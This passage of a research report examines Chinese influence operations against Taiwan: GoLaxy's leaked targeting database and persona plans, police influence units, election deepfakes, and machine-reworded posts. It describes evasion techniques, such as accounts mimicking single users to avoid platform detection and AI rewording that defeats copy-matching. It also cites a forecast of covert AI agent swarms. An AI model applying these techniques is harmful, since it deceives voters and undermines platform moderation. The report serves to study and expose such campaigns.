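GoLaxy assembled a much broader database for Taiwan. It has detailed files on 170 politicians, including President Lai, that record their party, career, birthplace, home, education and religion. It also covers 75 parties, 1,478 companies, about 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic associations. A "knowledge graph" connects each party to its leaders, their offices and map coordinates, and has a field for the party's "attitude toward China". A user could ask which politicians from the DPP and its allies organise anti-China campaigns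 in a particular place, or which politicians on the KMT's side control important positions.

The database also holds about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, about as many as Taiwan has people. It is unclear how GoLaxy got these records or how current they are. GoLaxy told The New York Times that its products are "mainly based on open-source data", which is only barely consistent with holding these records. The Taipei Times also reports that users can match the data with 6.2 million articles and posts and about 5,000 social media accounts marked as targets. GoLaxy calls this "virtual-real mapping", which appears to mean linking an online identity to the person or group behind it.

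A separate project was to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and classify the people in them as hardline, friendly, swing or objective, with at least 1,000 key people in each category. Someone trying to stir up a quarrel could use the lists to choose people to provoke or court.

The content tools rewrite a draft in several styles or combine source material into a longer piece for a chosen audience. GoLaxy also wanted at least 100 personas that would imitate the preferences, reasoning and speech of their target audience. They would converse in Mandarin, English and Hoklo (often called Taiwanese), using text, photographs, audio and video in ten scripted scenarios. The Taipei Times wrote that GoLaxy had created the personas, while The Online Citizen describes them as a plan. A plan seems likelier, because "at least 100 personas", like "at least 50,000 articles", sounds like a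 target in a project proposal.

GoLaxy's design for distributing content uses hundreds of accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram that post, comment and repost automatically. But its staff wrote that they had trouble creating large numbers of convincing accounts without the platforms noticing. Ohlberg adds that they struggled on Facebook in particular and were short of money. They responded by making each account behave like one ordinary person. This makes the accounts harder to detect but takes far more work than running bots in bulk, which limits the size of the network.

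Better text does not remove this limit. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian network whose operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57, on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

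### Who buys from GoLaxy

Page 379 of the leak lists GoLaxy's active clients. They include the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission; and the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy towards the island. PLA Unit 61716, the official designation of Base 311, is also on the list. In 2018, researchers at the base were asking for software to track changes in mood on social platforms. GoLaxy sells such software, but the list does not show which product the base bought, or when.

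The client list is fairly credible. The New York Times reported that GoLaxy had also worked for the Ministry of State Security and China's internal security agencies, and former American officials told the paper that US spy agencies had information confirming this work. After the paper's reporters contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. According to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), one deleted blog post showed that GoLaxy had pitched its AI tools to senior police and security officials. That post is stronger evidence than the deletions, since an innocent company might also take down pages that journalists were asking about.

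GoLaxy relies on other firms. It works with Zhongke Ruijian, another offshoot of the Academy, to create virtual personas. Its other partners include subsidiaries of Baidu and two companies that the US government blacklisted in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. A customer may therefore receive a system with parts from several suppliers, some of which may know little about its final use.

Weaker evidence suggests that the PLA paid a data company for election work in Taiwan well before generative AI. Three audio files that circulated online in October 2025 supposedly record the head of a PLA research institute and the manager of a Beijing data firm speaking before Kaohsiung's 2018 mayoral election. The Taipei Times (2025), citing Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that the speakers implied a budget of 20 million yuan (about US$3 million) for that race and the 2020 presidential election. The manager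 also talks of raising the number of Taiwanese Facebook accounts in the firm's data from 5.8 million to 60 million, more than twice Taiwan's population. An unnamed national security official described the recordings to the Yomiuri. Voices are now easy to clone, so the recordings are weak evidence unless they are technically authenticated.

In January, the Taipei Times (2026) reported the view of Taiwan's NSB that the Communist Party has combined party, government, military and private-company resources for cognitive warfare. GoLaxy's client list is consistent with that view, but it does not show who gives the orders.

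### How much the papers prove

Goldstein and Benson presented their find as proof that AI propaganda had arrived. In their New York Times essay, which also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy was already running AI propaganda operations and had used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) more cautiously uses the phrase "apparently deployed". New York Times reporters who also read the documents could not tell whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. The company denied building a bot network or doing any election work.

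The reporters were right to be cautious. The evidence on Taiwan is strongest for monitoring, where there is an actual report, and for the database. In December 2023 GoLaxy also recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters, and Goldstein and Benson say it recommended using bot networks too. But nobody has shown that a client followed the advice. Goldstein and Benson also acknowledged that the papers contained no examples of the conversations AI personas were supposed to hold.

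The actual campaigns described in the papers mostly used old methods. During the pandemic, GoLaxy tried to win support for China's lockdown policy by using fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of it. Russian troll farms had used similar methods. The effort seems to have made little difference, since public opposition eventually forced Beijing to abandon the policy.

Doublethink Lab found four accounts that it confidently attributed to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers named in the papers had followed or befriended two of them. One of the four was still active in March 2026. Ohlberg reports that the accounts were at an early stage of development and did not appear to be part of any sophisticated campaign. Across the industry, fully automatic systems still seemed to be largely in testing, and most products depended on human operators.

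GoLaxy's staff were asking for money, so they had reason to exaggerate. Their claim that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments" is too vague to check. Their admission about account creation is more believable because it makes the product look worse, though describing an expensive problem could also help them get funding. James Mulvenon, an American specialist on Chinese information operations, called GoLaxy "incredibly important" but doubted that it could do all it promised. "Information operations are harder than they sound," he told The New York Times.

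The papers are also old. Most have no date, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before Chinese companies had strong language models that anyone could download. GoLaxy has since added DeepSeek, one of those models, to its public platform, so its writing tools are probably much better than those in the leak. Even so, webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt researchers found AI-assisted personas around the November 2026 elections but did not find the individually targeted messages that GoLaxy had been exploring.

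### Three hundred operators in one province

OpenAI's February 2026 report shows the government side. The company banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to one of these status reports, 300 operators in the user's province were working on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI inferred that China had at least hundreds of people doing this work, with thousands of fake accounts.

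These teams already used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, write content and draft internal paperwork. The user claimed that the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese language models that an office can run on its own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it is plausible because the models are free to download. If so, a police bureau can generate text without a contractor, and a company like GoLaxy has to sell what is harder to copy, such as its data on Taiwan and its account management.

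Like GoLaxy's papers, the status reports came from someone with an interest in looking effective, but OpenAI could check some of them against public posts. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. OpenAI's models did not appear to have generated the posts.

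The campaign reached hardly anyone. The most popular of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views, and the user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In a separate update, the user reported that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The figure is probably accurate, because it reflects poorly on the unit. Even with hundreds of staff, the police evidently had the same trouble with foreign platforms that GoLaxy's engineers described.

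The user also described harassing individual critics. In one campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X, more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments and sent terrorist images by private message. Such a campaign doesn't need a large audience because its target is the person receiving the messages. In some reports, the user claimed that dissidents had posted less or given up altogether, and OpenAI thought these claims were worth taking seriously.

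People outside the police also do this work by hand. In a later case, published in June, OpenAI (2026) describes accounts probably run by a social media team at a private Chinese technology company. The operators wrote prompts in simplified Chinese, asking for posts in English and Chinese in which they posed as Americans opposed to new data centres. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so they had to connect through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

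## Fabricated video and audio

Chinese police operators and contractors have used language models mainly for posts and paperwork. Among AI-made material, Taiwan's fact-checkers have examined video and audio most closely, and the best-documented early case began with a book.

### The "Secret History" of Tsai Ing-wen

In late 2023 a 318-page document called *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen* appeared online. Its anonymous authors accused Tsai, Taiwan's president from 2016 to 2024, of corruption and promiscuity. Li (2024), a research fellow at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, calls the contents baseless rumours in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*. Tsai could not stand for a third term, but Lai was her vice-president.

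The fullest account of the campaign is *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), by the Australian security think tank ASPI. Someone uploaded the book to Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Operators linked to Spamouflage had earlier used Zenodo for a document claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. Whoever prepared the book had deleted all of its metadata except the name of WPS, a word processor from the Chinese company Kingsoft that few people outside mainland China use.

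On 2 January 2024, eleven days before the vote, accounts linked to Spamouflage began flooding X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about the book. They also sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators, who could have given the book a real audience just by arguing about it. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* (Hung, Fu and colleagues) reports that the book also reached Instagram and Wikipedia.

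The videos started on 4 January. By 10 January, Spamouflage-linked channels had posted at least 490 on YouTube that mentioned the book, and YouTube then suspended all the channels. In some of the videos, AI-generated presenters read the text aloud. ASPI identified one presenter as an avatar from the American company D-ID, which offers it only to paying subscribers. Another video seemed to have been made with Weta365, an app from the Chinese firm Mobvoi. Mobvoi's website showed Chinese police using Weta365 for training videos, and ASPI suggested that the firm might have deeper ties to the security services. The advertisement is weak evidence of such ties, since police forces buy ordinary software too.

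The AI-generated presenters played a fairly modest role. The operators did not have to find and film people willing to read libels about a sitting president, and they could turn a book into clips that might reach some of the many voters who would not read it.

The operators distributed the videos in conventional ways. Li found that several fake accounts shared them first and that other fake accounts left identical comments on the posts. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau noted that Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, then boosted the AI-made videos of this period. The videos spread from there to Taiwanese groups that usually discuss entertainment, religion or neighbourhood affairs. These groups were probably the operators' best chance of reaching voters because they have real members. None of the investigators reported how many people watched.

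The American research firm Graphika had earlier found pro-Beijing propagandists using fake anchors to read the news for an outlet that did not exist, as Democracy Digest's *Spamouflage* notes. In late 2023 ASPI observed a separate group of YouTube channels, run from China, that used AI voices to argue that China was winning the technology war with the United States. Those channels drew just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Unlike the "Secret History" channels, which lasted about a week, they had time to build an audience, and they did not have to persuade anyone of a scandal.

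### Forged statements in the 2024 campaign

Most of the other fakes attributed invented words to real people. The first appeared five months before the vote. At 8 p.m. on 16 August 2023, several newsrooms received an email with a 58-second recording in which a man who sounded like Ko Wen-je of the TPP attacked Lai's visit to the United States and claimed that Lai's team had paid people 800 dollars each to attend a welcoming party. The TPP denied that Ko had said it and went to the Investigation Bureau. According to Hung and colleagues, outside experts who examined the clip for a fact-checking organisation could not say for certain whether it was forged. On 25 August the Bureau announced that it was very probably a deepfake. The same nine-day delay in January would have outlasted the campaign.

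In November, while the KMT and TPP were negotiating a joint ticket, an obscure YouTube account posted a video in which Lai appeared to praise the idea and say that the two parties represented mainstream opinion. He had said the opposite on 16 November. The Taiwan FactCheck Center compared the clip with television footage of the original speech and found that the forger had cut out the word "not". Lai's lips did not match the sound, and parts of the voice overlapped. Experts thought that an AI tool might have produced or altered the voice. Cutting a word to reverse a speaker's meaning is an old technique, and any competent video editor could have done most of the forgery without AI.

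A TikTok video from December started as a joke about Xi Jinping, China's leader. In it Xi told the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote and not to mess it up. An account that regularly mocked Xi was among the first to post it, and labelled it as mockery. Other users then added captions presenting it as a sign of Xi's goodwill and his support for the KMT and TPP candidates. The Center traced the pictures to news footage from 2018, in which Xi was talking about talent and innovation. A thin line across his forehead and odd edges around his face showed where the forger had altered the footage.

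Late that month another TikTok clip showed Rob Wittman, an American congressman, openly endorsing Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim. It spread to Reddit, Facebook and PTT. Fact-checkers found the original, a 2022 interview with a Washington television station about the war in Ukraine, and could hear that the voice was different. Li points out that Taiwanese viewers were unlikely to notice, because few of them know Wittman's voice. The clip appeared to help the DPP, but the accompanying posts stressed that the United States was taking sides for the first time, which would also suit anyone who wanted to portray Lai as Washington's candidate.

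In the final month, Lai seemed to call himself "immoral Lai" and admit that his party was full of scandals in a recording on YouTube and Facebook. Forensic analysts concluded that the voice was synthetic, although the content alone should have made most listeners suspicious. In another video, an AI-generated host repeated a decade-old rumour that Lai had mistresses and children with them. The host's lip movements and the blurred objects behind her showed that the video was fake. The Center found 101 fake accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had first posted between September and December 2022, so somebody had prepared them a year or more before using them.

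The last known fake of the campaign involved Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, who had dropped out of the presidential race in November 2023. On election day, 13 January 2024, Spamouflage accounts posted audio on YouTube in which a voice like Gou's endorsed one of the remaining candidates, though Gou had made no such statement. That April, Microsoft's threat analysts reported that the audio was probably AI-generated, and that this was the first time they had seen a state-backed group use such content to try to influence a foreign election. They also reported that YouTube removed the audio before it reached many people.

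Hung and colleagues list two alleged sex videos of DPP politicians among their AI fakes, but the evidence that AI was used is weaker here. In one case, the video first appeared on a foreign pornographic website, and rumour-mongers then attached the politician's name to it, which requires no AI. Outsiders could not tell whether the video was genuine, and the politician's campaign could not easily have it removed.

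### Why cheap fakes still dominated

The Taiwan FactCheck Center published its first overview of the campaign's fakes, *Seeing is not believing* (Li, 2023), on 25 December 2023. Most of the misleading videos were still cheap fakes. These were often about the voting process, while the deepfakes usually showed politicians making statements. One video that supposedly proved a rigged count had circulated in earlier elections and came back with a slightly different claim.

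Cheapfakes, such as real footage with a misleading caption, have some advantages over synthetic video. Real footage of a polling station has no strange lip movements, and a caption is enough to convince someone who already distrusts the count. But viewers can compare a forged speech with what the politician actually said, and Taiwan's television stations film the leading candidates almost every day.

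The Center's follow-up in February 2024 covered the period from late December to the vote, when several new AI videos appeared. It found a wider range of formats, especially invented hosts who told stories about Tsai and Lai. The Center's staff also tried the software and could make a decent AI video in less than thirty minutes. But the follow-up did not count the cheap fakes again, so it does not show that AI had overtaken them by election day.

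### The months between elections

Forgers kept working after the vote, and from October 2024 the Taiwan FactCheck Center noticed many deepfakes of Taiwanese legislators and television pundits on TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese sister app. Shortly after the PLA's 14 October exercise around Taiwan, a clip spread in which Yu Pei-chen, a retired major general, appeared to say he would surrender if Chinese troops landed. 馬 (2024), in *于北辰、王瑞德互相舉報台獨?*, reported that the forger had put a false voice over real talk-show footage. Yu's mouth and movements looked unnatural, but other users quoted the fake statements as real, and the clips spread to Facebook and LINE, the messaging app that most Taiwanese use.

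Yu told the Center that Chinese users had been making such videos of him since May 2024, when Beijing put him on a list of separatists to punish. They also imitated Puma Shen.

In July 2025 Taiwan voted on whether to recall KMT legislators. Fake videos of Tsai endorsing the recall drew thousands of interactions, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025), a machine-written summary of news reports. Officials and experts suspected a coordinated campaign, possibly with Chinese links, but the summary gives no evidence of who made the videos. FactLink, a Taiwanese group founded by veteran fact-checkers, studied AI-made images and clips that attacked the recall campaigners. Its investigators argued in TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy* that this material was more dangerous to democracy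 than ordinary disinformation and harder to debunk.

Some of the fakes were poorly made. In January 2026, AI videos showed girls from Jianguo High School, a boys' school in Taipei, speaking in favour of unification in Taiwanese accents. OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Deepfake Videos for Political Propaganda Targeting Taiwan* (2026) records that the videos attracted ridicule as well as concern. The accents were convincing, but the videos showed the lack of local knowledge that PLA researchers complain about.

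Another case had little to do with politics. On 28 April 2026 a student on a scooter hit a police officer in Tainan from behind, and a coach then ran over and killed him. Surveillance footage circulated in which the student repeatedly checked her scooter for damage and ignored the injured officer. Large numbers of people tracked her down online and abused her. The Taiwan FactCheck Center established that someone had altered the footage with AI. 張 (2026), in *台南警車禍畫面遭AI變造 專家揪出中國網軍操作 幕後黑手曝光！*, reports that Doublethink Lab traced the footage to a source with suspected links to Borderless, a Chinese content farm (a business that publishes cheap material in bulk to attract traffic).

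### The "noxparable" videos

The name Borderless came up again days before the November 2026 local elections, when BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and the Taiwanese news outlet The Reporter published a joint investigation. They had found more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP since May 2025. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. The videos had tens of millions of views across several platforms, more than half of them in the last four months before the vote. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarises the findings.

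The main targets were Lai, Shen and Tsai. Some videos made factual claims, such as that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan if war broke out, which the president's office called completely untrue. Others revived the rumour that Tsai had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics, though the university had confirmed in 2019 that it was genuine. Many others only made the politicians look silly. Lai appeared in a McDonald's uniform and in children's clothes, and Tsai danced to the latest trends. The videos portrayed the KMT candidate Ko Chih-en much more favourably. One staged a classroom fight between her and Shen.

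The most widely shared video put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Shen denied the accusation and filed a complaint. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese fact-checking organisation had the footage examined and confirmed that it was a deepfake. Watchout, a Taiwanese civic group, found a Facebook page that had posted an AI-made picture of Shen using drugs. One of the page's managers was in China, and the page shared an advertising sponsor with the *Straits Herald*, a Chinese state newspaper, according to Radio Free Asia's *AI假账号、政治迷因、广告投放 中国介入台湾地方选举多管齐下* (2026).

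BBC Verify and The Reporter based the link between the "noxparable" videos and China on four clues:

- Some of the accounts that spread them had connections to Borderless, which Taiwan's NSB had previously accused of cognitive warfare.
- Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan mixed in simplified characters.
- Many accounts had locations in mainland China or Hong Kong.
- They posted mostly during normal office hours.

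The office hours are the weakest clue. They suggest people doing a job rather than a hobby, but not whether they do it in Taipei or Beijing, which share a time zone. The locations and the simplified characters are stronger evidence, especially together, and make Chinese operators very likely.

It is less clear who those operators work for. SETN's *新聞幕後／藍營控沈伯洋買網軍 資安專家揭真相：來源是中國內容農場* (2026) reports that in October a Taipei councillor accused Shen of buying an online army because many pages were supporting him at the same time. A security expert traced the pages to Borderless, a company based in Hebei province that runs large numbers of pages for profit through foreign connections. A company that was only following Beijing's orders would be unlikely to promote Shen, whom Beijing had sanctioned. The expert still believed that the Chinese authorities were often behind such manipulation.

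Traffic alone may explain much of this. The governing party is a natural target for mockery, and a content farm may have found that jokes about Lai earn more than jokes about the opposition. Traffic is a weaker explanation for the flattering videos of Ko Chih-en. The evidence is consistent with a commercial operator that sometimes takes political work, but nobody has published a contract or an instruction that would prove it.

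Some of the 2026 fakes came from inside Taiwan. In July Wei Chun-yu, a satirist affiliated with the KMT, released a video about a cooking oil scandal. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) uses it to illustrate the problem of political deepfakes. *陽明交大科法所長：AI政治宣傳不能沒界線 深偽賴清德聲音是犯罪* (陶, 2026) reports on an AI video from the same week that closely imitated Lai's voice and manner of speaking. The video's title puns on the word for oil. The head of a university institute of technology law objected that the public could mistake it for a real speech, and said it went beyond humour and might be a crime.

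In October prosecutors in Taoyuan sought the detention of a man suspected of spreading deepfake audio of Shen, according to Ripple's *男子涉散布沈伯洋深偽音檔 桃檢拘提聲押*. Early in November Shen's campaign reported another clip that cloned his voice, and Meta took it down 73 minutes later, according to SETN's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026). Voice clones are so cheap to make that the existence of one is almost no evidence of who made it.

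### How many people saw them

Three investigations put figures on the AI videos of 2026, and the figures measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Audience | What the audience figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Verify and The Reporter | More than 500 fake videos since May 2025 | Tens of millions of views | Those videos |
| Taiwan's government | More than 2,150 AI videos from about 260 accounts | About 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares | Those videos |
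| FactLink | 158 Facebook accounts that made or shared AI political clips | 675 million views | Every video the accounts posted |

FactLink published its study on 4 December, six days after the vote. More than 100 of the 158 accounts had posted the same videos, which is good evidence that they drew on common material, though popular clips also spread without coordination. Facebook shows which countries a page's managers are in for some of the accounts, and 28 of these had a manager outside Taiwan at the time or previously. Those managers were not necessarily in China, and the accounts with no public information could be either foreign or local.

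FactLink's total of 675 million views, about 34 for each eligible voter in Taiwan, covers every video the accounts published, political or not. Watchout found political pages that looked Taiwanese and paid to promote posts about pets, travel and folk customs, in order to attract people who do not normally follow politics. Such a page could collect millions of views for its pet videos and far fewer for its attacks on Shen. The total therefore shows how large an audience the accounts could reach, but it is only an upper limit on views of their political videos.

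The government's figures come from an internal report that Reuters obtained and that *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉!《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯* (曾, 2026) summarises. Most of the videos attacked DPP politicians and policies, and some accused Shen of having bullied others as a student, which Shen denies. The videos averaged roughly 1,100 interactions each, which is respectable for a small page and far better than the Chinese police campaign against Japan's prime minister appears to have done. But a few popular videos could have raised the average while hundreds of others drew little attention, and the totals do not exclude interactions from fake accounts.

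The three figures can't be added together because they all covered AI videos attacking the DPP in roughly the same period, so the same clip could appear in each.

### Comparing the two elections

The number of fabricated videos probably rose between 2024 and 2026, but it is unclear by how much. The difference is smaller than it looks, since Spamouflage posted 490 videos about one book in a single week, while the "noxparable" network took about eighteen months to produce a similar number. The 2026 videos were more varied, however, and far more people are known to have seen them. The government's list of 2,150 also suggests growth, but nobody compiled a comparable list in 2024.

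A clearer change is that many of the videos no longer try to deceive. The forged recording of Ko in 2023 worked only if people believed it. The video of Lai working at McDonald's can make him look ridiculous even if nobody believes it, and a fact-checker who points out that he never worked there will only look humourless. This is what FactLink meant by calling the material harder to debunk. The change also makes it very hard to tell a foreign campaign from ordinary political satire, since Taiwanese users mock their politicians in the same way with the same tools.

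Ridicule was already in use before the 2024 vote, when one Chinese hashtag mocking Lai had more than 8.5 million views, according to New Straits Times' *Taiwan voters face flood of pro-China disinformation*. Deception also continued in 2026, as the drug video shows. Generative AI has mostly made it easy to illustrate a joke with the politician's own face. BBC Verify's experts thought the campaign was meant to damage the DPP, crowd out debate about policy, deepen divisions and weaken trust in democracy. Mockery could do all of that without making a false claim, but the makers' intentions cannot be established from the videos alone.

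The campaigns now also continue from one election to the next. In 2024, the AI presenters appeared in the last few weeks of the campaign and disappeared when YouTube suspended their channels. The "noxparable" videos started two months before the recall vote of July 2025 and continued until the local elections, so the operators already had accounts, followers and a stock of characters when the campaign for Taipei began. They also reused old stories, and Tsai was still one of the main targets two years after she left office in May 2024.

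Better monitoring accounts for part of the difference. In 2023 fact-checkers mostly worked clip by clip. By 2026 they were also following networks of accounts and adding up their audiences, which produces larger totals. The watermark also helped, because anyone could search for "noxparable". Operators who left no mark would be much harder to count. In 2024, YouTube's suspensions removed much of the evidence, and ASPI complained at the time that platforms gave researchers no access to archives of removed content.

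Official records provide little evidence on election deepfakes in Taiwan. Taiwan amended its election laws in 2023 so that candidates could ask the police to examine suspected deepfakes, but according to Lin, nobody had reported an election deepfake through that mechanism by October 2026.

Both sets of figures depend on what outsiders can see. Watchout focused on Facebook and Threads because they publish more information that researchers can check, but its chief operating officer warned that they were not necessarily the worst affected platforms. FactLink's director of investigations added that private LINE groups were an important channel, but investigators could hardly observe them. The fake clip of General Yu reached LINE in 2024, but nobody outside those groups knows how many people watched it there.

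## Machine-written text and invented people

Fact-checkers exposed forged videos of Lai by finding the television footage of what he had really said. A machine-written post that calls him a warmonger has no original to compare it with, may contain no false statements, and can look exactly like a post by an angry voter. Investigators therefore know less about AI-written text in Taiwan than about AI-made video. Occasionally a surviving trace of the model proves that the operator used one. More often, investigators infer AI use from patterns in the writing, or an official suspects it without offering evidence that outsiders can check.

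### One message in many wordings

Operators of fake accounts used to rely mostly on copying. In late 2023, Graphika found more than 800 fake Facebook accounts and 13 pages reposting the same videos ahead of Taiwan's presidential election (Michigan Public, 2023). Graphika could not establish who ran the network, but the repetition tied the accounts to one another. Internet users call repeatedly pasted text "copypasta". *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) uses "AIPasta" for the newer method, in which a language model rewords the message so that the posts look like many people's separate opinions.

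Investigators searching for copied posts need to measure how similar two posts are. A common measure is the Jaccard score, the number of distinct words the posts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Identical posts score 1, and posts with no words in common score 0.

Suppose an operator wants to spread the idea that Taiwanese soldiers would die for American interests. One account writes "the government will send our sons to die for America", and another writes "Washington wants a war and our boys will pay for it". The posts contain 18 different words in total and share three ("will", "our" and "for"), so the score is 3/18, or about 0.17. Two unrelated posts could easily share that many small words. If the investigators' software only flags pairs that score above 0.8, it will miss this one, and if they lower the threshold far enough to catch it, they will also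 flag a great many real people. Written Chinese also has no spaces, so the software has to decide where each word ends before it can count anything.

Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, applied this score to X posts from the days of two American presidential debates. Within groups of posts on the same theme, the average score was 0.99 in 2016 and 0.27 in 2024, a change they consider consistent with generative AI. But the inference of AI use is weak, because the two collections are very different. The 1,063 posts from 2016 came from accounts that the platform had linked to a Russian operation, and many of the identical texts were reposts. The 132,923 posts from 2024 came from a general collection about the election, so many were presumably written by ordinary voters. One large group was about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which plenty of Americans would have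 discussed in their own words that night. The study is more useful for showing how little a search for copied text finds when every post has its own wording.

Cho and Yoon sorted the posts into themes with a technique that can partly replace copy-matching. A model turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts that have similar meanings, and software groups the posts whose lists are close together. It would probably group the two invented posts about war together, along with posts by Taiwanese people who sincerely hold the same view. Similar meaning is therefore only a reason to look at how the accounts behave.

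### Taiwanese usage and narrow audiences

Text written on the mainland needs traditional characters and Taiwanese vocabulary to pass as local in Taiwan. Some simplified characters correspond to two or more traditional ones, and a crude converter sometimes picks the wrong one. Mainlanders write "hair" and "send out" with the same character, for example, while the Taiwanese use two different ones. A video is usually *shipin* on the mainland and *yingpian* in Taiwan. A language model can choose the right form from the context, so an operator who uses one should make far fewer mistakes.

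Because of this, correct Taiwanese usage is no longer much evidence that the writer is Taiwanese, though simplified characters still suggest a careless mainland operator.

Daepp and colleagues call tailoring messages to narrow groups "Precision Propaganda". Billion Lee, a co-founder of the Taiwanese monitoring group Cofacts, told Defense One (2024) that China could use big data to aim posts at specific individuals. GoLaxy had the same aim when it planned personas to match their target audiences. The evidence that anyone has done this in Taiwan is much weaker, partly because the targets may be the only people who see such messages, and for now this use of AI is only suspected.

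Some researchers expect operators to combine these methods. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, describes groups of AI agents that run personas, coordinate covertly and settle into online communities. Schroeder said in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) that such agents would "probe audiences with many variants, measure responses and amplify the winners". He worries most about "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees. Li Bicheng's 2019 design had much the same aim and feedback loop. Schroeder's paper is a forecast, though, and investigators of the 2026 campaigns in Taiwan kept finding signs of human staff.

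### Interviews in Taiwan and India

*Generative Propaganda* is useful because it draws on the accounts of people who had seen AI propaganda firsthand or made it. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, and collected 64 hours of material. They visited Taiwan from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, a period that included the presidential election, and spoke to people they call "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists, civic technologists and security specialists. In India, which they visited in June 2024 just after the national election, they also interviewed "creators", including political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

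The defenders in both places had expected people to use AI mainly for deepfakes that would deceive voters about candidates and events, but they saw relatively few of these. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told the researchers that people in India had ended up using deepfakes to contact voters and make political memes.

The researchers sorted the uses that showed candidates by whether the AI was obvious or hidden and whether the material promoted or attacked the person shown. The usual idea of a deepfake covers only hidden attacks, such as the forged recording of Ko Wen-je in 2023. Many of the Indian creators used AI openly, with labels or a cartoonish style, and often praised the candidate. They wanted to persuade people, and making the AI obvious lowered the risk of legal trouble or a damaged reputation.

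Taiwan's defenders described a different problem, in which deception was one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain opinions appear to be. In this kind of astroturfing, each post could express a plausible opinion, but the number of people who seemed to hold it would be false. AI saved labour by helping operators work in more languages, turn text into other formats, and vary their posts enough to get past moderators and detection software.

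This is why Daepp and colleagues think the focus on deepfakes is misleading. It leads defenders to concentrate on recognising forged faces and voices, which is no help against a thousand reworded comments. It also makes the restraints on misuse look more widespread than they are. An Indian consultant has to worry about clients, reputation and the law, but an operator abroad who posts under false names has little to fear from any of these.

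The argument is convincing, although its evidence on Taiwan is second-hand. The researchers did not interview the people who ran Chinese campaigns, so the use of AI to write text is inferred from what Taiwan's monitors saw or concluded. The fieldwork also ended six days after the 2024 vote, and Taiwan has seen many more AI videos since then. Most of those fit the theory quite well because they were open mockery. Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan’s 2024 Protests* (2026) also describes people in Taiwan using cute AI-made pictures for partisan attacks on each other. But the drug video of Puma Shen was meant to deceive viewers, so defenders still need tools to detect deepfakes.

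### The prompt in the editing history

The clearest direct evidence of AI-written text aimed at Taiwan is a line from an AI prompt that someone forgot to remove from a Chinese content farm's post. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and RAND, leads the team that found it. According to Jao (2026), in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, someone deleted the line within two minutes of publication, but it remained in the post's editing history.

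The prompt asked for an article to be rewritten for a Taiwanese audience, in traditional Chinese, in no more than 500 words, and without losing historical accuracy. These instructions tell us quite a lot:

- An article already existed, so the operator was using the model as an editor and had not asked it to invent a story.
- The operator named Taiwan as the audience. Traditional characters alone would not have shown this, since people in Hong Kong and many Chinese communities overseas read them too. Jao considers this the most important point.
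- The request for accuracy suggests that the operator knew models make things up, or at least did not want obvious errors in a piece about history. It also means that the finished article may have been factually correct.

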